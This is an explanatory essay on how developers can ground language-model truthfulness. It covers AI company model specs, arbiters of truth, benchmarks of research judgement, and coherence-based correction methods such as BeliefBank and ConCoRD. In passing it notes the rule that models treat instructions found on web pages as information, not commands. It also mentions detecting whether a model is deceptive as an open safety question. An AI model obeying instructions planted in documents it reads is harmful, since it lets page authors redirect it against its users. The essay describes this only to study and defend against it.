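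OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The company reorganised it around five values in October 2026, as explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In August, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, like those in NewsGuard's leading questions.

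OpenAI told its models in a 2025 version of its Model Spec to be objective by default, not to steer users towards a view, and to describe the significant positions on disputed questions fairly, especially those backed by reliable sources. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec philosophically and practically similar to the previous one. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Disagreement between two respectable sources is one of those cases.

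Both companies tell their models to treat instructions found in a document or on a web page as information, not as commands. This keeps a model from following instructions on a page, but the model can still be misinformed by what the page says. Germain's article gave no instructions, so the rule didn't apply to it.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly over official bodies. Anthropic explicitly allows Claude to depart from their positions, while OpenAI puts more weight on reliable sources and neutrality. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Many aerosol scientists disagreed, and the WHO revised its guidance in 2021. A model that deferred to the WHO would have repeated the mistake for a year, while one that followed Anthropic's rule could have reported the scientists' doubts. But Anthropic's rule depends on the model being good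 at weighing evidence. On most medical questions an official body is more likely to be right than a model that disagrees with it, and the models in the earlier study of information discernment judged the reliability of sources poorly.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by choosing the documents themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to the announcement as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. An index like this should keep out the Pravda network and most other unreliable material on the open web. It wouldn't have kept out the 146 practices that later trials reversed, because those had support in the medical literature.

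### Who decides what counts as true?

Governments could also choose the sources. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which first proposed holding AI to standards of truthfulness, calls for institutions to test AI systems before release and judge complaints about them afterwards. It warns that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. Because AI systems may come to produce a large share of what people read, capturing these institutions could do more damage than censoring newspapers one at a time.

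Evans and colleagues responded in part by proposing a narrow standard, which is that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. A model that calls the Earth flat is negligent. A model that repeated the WHO's statement in March 2020 probably wasn't, and neither was one that reported the dissenting scientists. The standard therefore lets models report either side of a real dispute, and judges need to rule only on what was reasonable given the evidence. Nor does anyone have to establish what a model believes, as they would under a rule against lying. But someone still has to decide how likely a falsehood must be before it is unacceptable, and a captured institution could decide that badly. Evans and colleagues did not claim to have solved this problem. They thought that avoiding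 capture would take careful attention, and that the first standards would matter most because later ones would build on them.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two requirements for the models the US government buys. They must be truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions truthfully, putting historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

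In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies have to put the two principles into their contracts for language models and collect basic documentation from the seller, including its acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can end the contract of a company that fails to comply, and under the order the company may have to pay for the removal of its model.

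The truth-seeking requirement alone is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already ask of their models, but the order also takes a position on some of the disputed questions. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with that dogma. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is at least partly an empirical question, and the large body of research on it is contested. Depending on the reader, a model's summary of that evidence could count as truth-seeking under the first principle or as promoting a dogma under the second. The order applies only to federal purchases, but companies often sell the government much the same models that they sell everyone else.

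The order has some protection against abuse because it relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't create an agency to rule on individual answers. Evans and colleagues' proposal would give an arbiter more power than the federal rules do, but would aim to keep the arbiter independent. The government itself enforces the federal rules, as the customer.

### Questions without an answer key

Some questions have no privileged source to manipulate, because nobody knows the answer. This is true of many questions about the safety of future AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two examples: forecasting the risks from systems that don't exist yet, and detecting whether a model is being deceptive, which requires knowing what it believes and intends. Events will eventually show whether some forecasts were right, but claims about what a model believes may never be checked that way.

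The obvious substitute for a developer who wants to automate safety research is expert judgement. Baig and colleagues tried to build a test from it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

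At first the experts hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for preferences that the researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Researchers were always compared with people who had not taken part in the same discussion, which was sensible because discussion partners may have persuaded each other.

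Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers' scores agree with the official answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. These are the clearest cases in the collection, so the experts would agree less often about proposals in general.

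Models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the official answer 60% of the time, and the other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, with some as low as 41%. Part of the problem was a familiar sensitivity to order, since swapping two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs that came from different questions, where this mattered less, but with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points. General ability didn't seem to help much, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

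A low score here is hard to interpret because the test measures agreement with experts, who can share a mistake. A model with better judgement than the ten researchers would disagree with some of their answers and lose points for it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and pointed out that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The answers may therefore not reflect the best judgement of either the researchers or the models.

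Models look much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding model ran. The standard was the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently to reach the same results (the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests measure different skills and mostly used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. But in *TasteVal* a bad idea gets a bad score within hours, without people having to agree that it is bad.

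### Can a fallible source have authority of its own?

Sellars's argument that observation reports depend on other knowledge seems to apply with more force to documents, which a reader has to interpret as well as trust. *TASTE* provides some evidence of how much a reader's assessment depends on more than the text. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to estimate why researchers who had read the same proposals scored them differently. More than half of the disagreement came from how the researchers read the text or from what they already believed and valued. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the text, and in 6% both had found it confusing. In 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 23% they had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

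Moderate foundationalists can accept all of this because they already allow basic beliefs to be fallible. In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge extended their view to testimony, arguing that a person is entitled to accept what she understands someone to be telling her unless she has a stronger reason not to. She needs background knowledge to understand the words, but that knowledge need not give her an argument for the claim. For example, someone who asks a stranger for the time usually has no evidence about the stranger's watch, but on Burge's view she may still accept the answer.

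The philosopher Robert Audi's distinction between positive and negative dependence makes this reply clearer. A belief depends positively on another if it gets its justification from that belief. It depends only negatively if the other belief could destroy its justification, as learning that the stranger's watch has stopped would. Burge's reader depends on her other beliefs mostly negatively. By this standard, the rest of MMLU's answer key keeps its authority after we discover that 6.5% of the questions are faulty, but the discovery does give a reason to doubt the key when several strong models all give a different answer.

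Elizabeth Fricker objected in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that default trust permits gullibility, and that a hearer should always monitor a speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Germain's hot dog ranking supports her objection. Default trust works when other sources contradict false claims, and in a data void none do. A more suspicious reader would have noticed that the only evidence for the ranking was a page by Germain, who had put himself first. Burge could answer that this is itself a reason not to accept the claim. But a model can use such a reason only if it looks for it, so in practice the two views require much the same behaviour on the open web.

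Burge's reply is also less useful to a developer than to a reader. A reader can provisionally trust a single document, but a developer choosing between indexes or sets of raters has to compare competing sources, and default trust gives no reason to prefer one. The developer needs positive evidence of how reliable each source has been. That evidence is very strong for a proof checker and fairly good for an encyclopaedia, but there is hardly any for the ten researchers' opinions of proposals that nobody has carried out.

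## Can sources and consistency be combined?

Foundherentists hold that justification needs both experience and mutual support, and a developer can likewise combine checked sources with tests of consistency. When the two conflict, the developer needs a way to decide how much each should count. In Haack's crossword analogy, this is a matter for the solver's judgement. Paul Thagard's theory of coherence calculates it instead, and several systems for correcting language models use the same kind of calculation.

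### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) divides a set of claims into those to accept and those to reject. Two claims that fit together, perhaps because one explains the other, have a positive constraint between them, which is satisfied by accepting both or rejecting both. Two claims that conflict have a negative constraint, which is satisfied only by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one that satisfies the greatest total weight.

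This supplies the rule for combining considerations that BonJour's list lacked. It also answers the charge of circularity, since the calculation evaluates all the claims at once. But it can require a lot of computation. A set of 100 claims can be divided in about 10³⁰ ways, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that no fast method is likely to find the best division in every case. They also showed that a known approximation always reaches at least 87.8% of the best possible weight.

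A division and its mirror image score the same. If every accepted claim becomes rejected and every rejected claim accepted, each constraint that held before still holds. Contrast-consistent search left the same choice open. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore distinguish three kinds of coherence problem:

- A **pure** problem favours no claims in advance.
- A **foundational** problem accepts some claims from the start as self-justified.
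- A **discriminating** problem favours some claims, but can still reject them if they fit badly with the rest.

Thagard's own theory is of the third kind. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* lists its principles, including Data Priority, which favours the results of observation. An astronomer who follows this principle starts out trusting a measurement but can discard it if it conflicts with a theory that explains hundreds of other measurements.

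*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) shows how much can depend on which claim is favoured. Language models extracted claims from the transcript of the February 2025 meeting between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky and rated how well each pair fitted together. For six claims about ending the war in Ukraine, the best division put three on each side. One side included the claim that diplomacy should begin with a ceasefire, and the other included the claim that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless. The ratings gave no reason to accept either side over the other. Huntsman broke the tie by treating as an observation the claim that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and has consistently broken agreements. That choice determined whether each of the other claims was accepted, including a forecast that no observation can confirm. Huntsman's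 examples illustrate the method but don't measure whether it leads to more true conclusions.

The same approach can represent a trusted source as a constraint. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, point out that a developer can implement data priority by adding a constraint on a single claim. The constraint can have a weight, which lets other claims outweigh it, or it can be "hard", which means nothing can override it. Programs called weighted MaxSAT solvers handle such problems by looking for the truth values that minimize the total weight of broken constraints.

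### A swallow with gills

Suppose a language model assigns a probability to each of three claims about a swallow: that it is a bird, that it is a fish, and that it has gills. The rules are that no bird is a fish and that something has gills exactly when it is a fish. The penalty for rejecting a claim with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%.

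A model with confidences of 0.9 in "bird", 0.55 in "fish" and 0.6 in "gills" favours all three claims, which breaks the first rule. The repair with the lowest total weight is to reject "fish" and "gills", which have log-odds of 0.20 and 0.41 and so a total of 0.61. Rejecting "bird" would have a weight of 2.20. Log-odds are a natural choice of weight because, if the three judgements are independent, the repair with the lowest total is also the most probable combination that obeys the rules. Before the rules are applied, a bird that is not a fish and has no gills has a probability of 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.4, or 16.2%, against 3.3% for a fish with gills that is not a bird.

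Now suppose the confidences are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The rules are the same, but the cheapest repair is to reject "bird".

| | Accept "bird" only | Accept "fish" and "gills" only |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences 0.9, 0.55, 0.6 | **0.61** | 2.20 |
| Confidences 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.39 | **0.41** |
| The same, plus a source of weight 4 for "bird" | **4.39** | 4.41 |

In the second row, making the model consistent entrenches its error by removing the credit it originally gave to the truth. An independent source that calls the swallow a bird can reverse this, but only if its weight exceeds 4.39 − 0.41, or about 3.99. A source equally likely to err in either direction would have to be right about 98% of the time. One that is right 95% of the time has a weight of only 2.94, so the model would remain wrong.

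Accepting sources more readily isn't a general solution. Suppose the three claims are about a salmon, and the model again has confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Consistency alone now correctly rejects "bird". But if a source with a weight of 4 wrongly calls the salmon a bird, the solver rejects two true claims to accommodate it. The numbers are the same whether the source corrects the model or misleads it, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two cases.

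The swallow example may seem to conflict with a theorem in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* by Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025). They call a model coherent if it gives the same probabilities to answers when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They prove that replacing a model with the nearest coherent one never moves it further from an ideal coherent model. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 80% under one wording and 60% under another. If distance is the sum of squared differences, the nearest coherent model gives the answer 70% under both. If the answer is right, the error falls from 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If it is wrong, the error falls from 1.00 to 0.98.

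The model improves by the same small amount either way, and in the second case it remains confidently wrong. The guarantee also depends on choosing the nearest coherent model by a suitable measure. A solver that assigns definite truth values can instead move a model further from the truth. Mohri and colleagues' work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much a real model would gain.

### BeliefBank and ConCoRD

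The swallow comes from *BeliefBank* by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), which describes an early system for repairing a model's answers. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants and stored its answers. They also collected 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A MaxSAT solver then changed answers to reduce the total penalty for broken rules and overruled answers. The solver used Macaw's rescaled confidences instead of log-odds.

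F1, their measure of accuracy, falls both when a system misses true claims and when it accepts false ones. It rose from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100, and the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Macaw's errors suited this kind of repair. It labelled about 98% of the true claims as true, but only about 54% of the claims it accepted were true. When it wrongly classified a pine as a vertebrate, the error conflicted with several correct answers about the pine, so rejecting the error carried the smallest penalty.

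The repair could also introduce errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because rats have tails and catch mice. Together, these weak reasons outweighed the strong rule against calling a rat a cat. The test also favoured the system. People checked only some of the claims by hand, and the researchers labelled others using the same rules that the system enforces, so its answers will tend to match those labels.

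*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which replaces the collected rules with a second model that predicts whether one answer implies or contradicts another. For example, if a model answers "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia, the second model detects a conflict, and the solver changes the first answer to "Kabul". ConCoRD weights answers by their odds, which gives the same penalties as in the swallow example. Ignoring a conflict detected with 90% confidence adds a penalty of −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.30, before an adjustment that balances the two models.

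On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1 to 91.4. Using the collected rules instead made that model's answers slightly more consistent (93.4% against 92.0%) but less accurate (an F1 of 86.2). On questions about pictures, ConCoRD raised the accuracy of two other models by 5 and 2 percentage points.

Mitchell and colleagues also gave ConCoRD a sentence relevant to each question and fixed it as true, so that it could not be overruled. When a model named Canberra as Australia's first capital, a sentence about Melbourne's role after 1901 led ConCoRD to the right answer. But the average gain was small, with F1 rising by 1.4 to 1.9 points for three models, about a fifth of the gain from always choosing the best of each model's four candidate answers. For a question about when an embryo implants, the added sentence contained the answer but made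 the result worse. A system can therefore treat a source as true and still misidentify which answer the source supports.

Kassner and colleagues set the weights of their rules using 1,072 facts with known answers, and Mitchell and colleagues also tuned ConCoRD on questions with known answers, so neither system derived the balance between answers and rules from consistency. Mitchell and colleagues found that the balance between the two models mattered more than how confident the second model had to be before its judgements counted.

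### Newer ways to join facts and rules

Later researchers put the rules into training so that the model wouldn't need a solver each time it answered. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, fine-tune a model on a limited set of facts together with logical rules. For each rule, they calculate the probability that the model's answers obey it, treating the answers as independent, and use the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss.

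Suppose the rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal, and the model gives "flower" 90% and "mortal" 40%. Only an immortal flower breaks the rule, and that combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The probability of obeying the rule is therefore 46%, which gives a loss of 0.78. Training can reduce this loss by making the model more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers. The rule doesn't determine which belief to change. If a verified fact establishes that a daffodil is a flower, the only acceptable combination is a mortal flower. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, so the loss is 1.02, and training can reduce it only by raising the probability of one or both claims.

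Calanzone and colleagues report that models trained this way did better than ones that relied on an outside solver, and that they were more factually accurate and consistent than models given ordinary fine-tuning when few facts were available. Their experiments centred on Llama 2, an older family of models. Its largest version had answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

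Solvers have remained useful where the rules are exact. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* by Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026) treats the rules of Sudoku as hard constraints and a model's proposed digits as constraints the solver can reject. The solver finds the largest set of proposed digits that don't conflict, and the model gets this set as feedback for its next attempt. The feedback increased the number of puzzles solved, especially when the model worked on the whole board at once. Sudoku is an unusually favourable case because a proper puzzle has only one solution that fits both the printed digits and the rules, whereas most subjects allow many consistent answers.

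*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) relies more on the original text to make repairs. A model first translates a problem from ordinary language into formal rules. If the rules have no solution, the solver extracts a small set that can't all hold, and the model compares these with the wording of the problem and revises its translation. The contradiction shows where to look for a mistake, and the original text helps determine which rule to change. The solver wouldn't flag a translation error that leaves the rules consistent.

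Extending these checks to large bodies of ordinary text is still mostly a proposal. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) found that models could give reasonable ratings of the consistency of two claims. They also outlined a mathematical method for combining such ratings across laws or social media posts, but did not measure how well it works. Checking claims only in pairs also misses some conflicts. "The Earth is flat", "flat planets have red skies" and "the Earth has a blue sky" can't all be true, but any two of them can. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their definition, which uses only pairs, misses such conflicts.

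### Requiring both kinds of support

The methods so far weigh sources against consistency. A developer can instead require a claim to pass two tests, so that doing well on one can't make up for failing the other. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) defines a sequence of claims as coherently factual if each can be deduced from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted truths. A true statement fails this test if the steps that should support it are missing.

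Their example is a problem about a straight line with two unknown numbers, p and q. GPT-4 correctly found that p is 8, but made an arithmetic slip and gave q as −16.5 instead of −21.5. An earlier method, which judged each claim separately, removed the slip but also removed an equation needed to find p. The remaining claims were true, but a reader couldn't follow how the first led to the last. The new method removed the slip and kept the equation.

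It works as follows:

1. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and identifies which claims each one depends on.
2. The model answers the question five more times. A claim that rarely appears in those answers gets a high risk score.
3. The method removes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, along with any claim that depends on a removed one.
4. The researchers choose the threshold using answers that people have checked, so that what remains is coherently factual at least as often as the user requires.

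Step 4 relies on a statistical technique called conformal prediction. If the user accepts errors in 10% of answers and people have checked 99 answers, the technique guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of new filtered answers will be free of errors. With some further assumptions, the figure will be at most 91%. The guarantee applies only if the new questions come from the same source as those used for the checked answers. It covers answers as a group, so an individual answer may have less than a 90% chance of being right.

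On competition mathematics problems, the method achieved 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. The earlier method did not meet the stricter standard at the requested rates. The filtered claims were also a better starting point for another attempt. The table gives the percentage of answers with errors after GPT models completed the filtered solutions, compared with 28% before filtering.

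| Error rate the user accepts | Claims filtered together | Claims filtered separately |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 16.6 |
| 15% | 14.0 | 18.8 |

Filtering can remove the errors from a solution without leaving a correct answer. With an accepted error rate of 10%, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the earlier method. The method also needs an argument with a clear order. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the dependencies the model identified made no sense and were sometimes circular. A person's birthplace doesn't follow from her profession, so each fact needs its own evidence.

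Despite its name, coherent factuality is closer to foundationalism than to coherentism. Each step draws its support from accepted truths and earlier steps, not from later ones. The coherentist part is the risk score, which depends on agreement among the model's own answers. Human judgements then determine how far to trust that agreement. Those judgements are fallible too, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that whether a step needs justification depends on the reader. A mathematician may accept a step that a schoolchild would not.

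### How few verified labels are enough?

When rules connect many claims, a few checked facts can settle a lot of others. If someone verifies that a swallow is a bird, the rules also establish that it isn't a fish and has no gills. Kassner and colleagues had a person correct the mistakes in BeliefBank, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. The final F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier version of Calanzone and colleagues' work, found that training with rules improved on ordinary fine-tuning when only 5% to 10% of the facts were available. Both results come from the BeliefBank data, where the rules are unusually plentiful. Where no rules connect the claims, as with strangers' birthdays, checking one reveals nothing about the others.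 Rules also spread a mistaken correction as far as an accurate one.

*TraPO* (2025) also tests the combination, in reinforcement learning. It uses verified answers to reward a model on some questions and agreement among the model's own answers on the rest. The labelled questions also help select which of the unlabelled rewards to trust, by comparing how the model's performance develops during training. With labels for 10% of the questions, the model did nearly as well as when trained with all the labels.

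In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the labelled questions to learn how a model's internal features differ between correct and incorrect answers, then use those differences to estimate when the reward the model gives itself is reliable. With labels for 10% of the questions, they report better results than training with every label, and an advantage of 4.1% over the best competing methods. Extra correct labels are unlikely to do harm, so some of the improvement over training with every label may come from other differences in training.

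These gains are more encouraging than those from Canavan and colleagues' mixed training, which sometimes helped, but not reliably. One likely reason is that the labels in *TraPO* and *GeoMin* are for the same kind of problem as the unlabelled questions, while Canavan and colleagues had labels only for easy comparisons of numbers. The problems in *TraPO* and *GeoMin* also have answers that a program can check against a key. Labelling 10% of the questions can still be a lot of work, since a collection the size of DAPO would need more than 1,700 verified answers.

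Choosing carefully which questions people check could reduce how many they need to check. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes a method that selects examples for people to label and combines their labels with the model's pseudo-labels. The best questions to check presumably include some that the model gets confidently wrong, but these are hard to find because its answers to them agree with each other.

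Some newer methods also mix the two kinds of support within a single task. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to verify claims by breaking them into questions. Three of its seven rewards need a verified label. For unlabelled claims, it replaces one of those three with a reward based on the model's most common verdict. The paper's justification is that agreement and correctness are closely related when a document settles the claim. That is plausible for simple claims, but it fails when the model misreads the document the same way every time.

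*DE-Venus* (2026) groups methods of this kind by how many labels are available and how reliable they are. Its separate procedure for correcting possibly wrong labels makes it closer to Thagard's discriminating coherence than to a system in which every label is final. Keeping some human data in each generation of model-written text is a similar compromise, though it doesn't require anyone to have checked that data.

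### When should a source yield?

In the swallow example, a source should be overridden when the claims it contradicts have more total weight than the source and the claims it supports. Consistency can't supply these weights, so the developer has to estimate them from answers that someone has checked by other means.

Establishing a high weight takes a lot of checking. To be 95% sure that a source is right at least 98.2% of the time, as the swallow case requires, a developer would have to check 164 randomly chosen claims from it and find no mistakes. A source that is wrong on 6.5% of questions, the share of faulty questions in MMLU, would have a weight of about 2.67, and the model would outweigh it. Two such sources with independent errors would have a combined weight of 5.33 and would outweigh the model. If one had copied the other, their combined weight would still be 2.67.

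The model's own claims may also depend on one another. The calculation treated "fish" and "gills" as two independent judgements, each with a weight of 2.20. But the model may believe that the swallow has gills only because it believes the swallow is a fish. Its error then counts twice, as a copied report does. If "fish" and "gills" together have the weight of one judgement, the source needs a weight of only 1.79, which corresponds to being right about 86% of the time. A large set of consistent beliefs can therefore look much stronger than it is, and a system that ignores this will overrule good sources too often.

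Some designs avoid the problem by letting influence run only one way. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) proposes a graph in which definitions, assumptions and evidence support claims, and the claims support a conclusion. If a debate weakens one of the foundations, the conclusion's strength changes automatically, so it is clear what a failed source affects. But the calculation doesn't run in reverse, so a foundation that conflicts with well-supported conclusions doesn't become less credible unless someone challenges it directly.

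It is reasonable to make a proof checker impossible to overrule on whether a formal proof is valid, but much less reasonable to do the same for a web page or an answer key. The opposite policy, letting enough weak considerations outweigh anything, led BeliefBank to classify a rat as a cat.

A system can also report that the evidence is balanced. With a source of weight 4, the solver accepts that the swallow is a bird because 4.39 is slightly less than 4.41. On the assumptions behind those weights, the probability that it is a bird is only about 50%, but the solver outputs definite truth values, which don't show this. Huntsman suggests converting the best-scoring divisions into a probability for each claim. A model that did this could detect that its sources and its other beliefs were almost evenly matched, and look for another independent source before answering.
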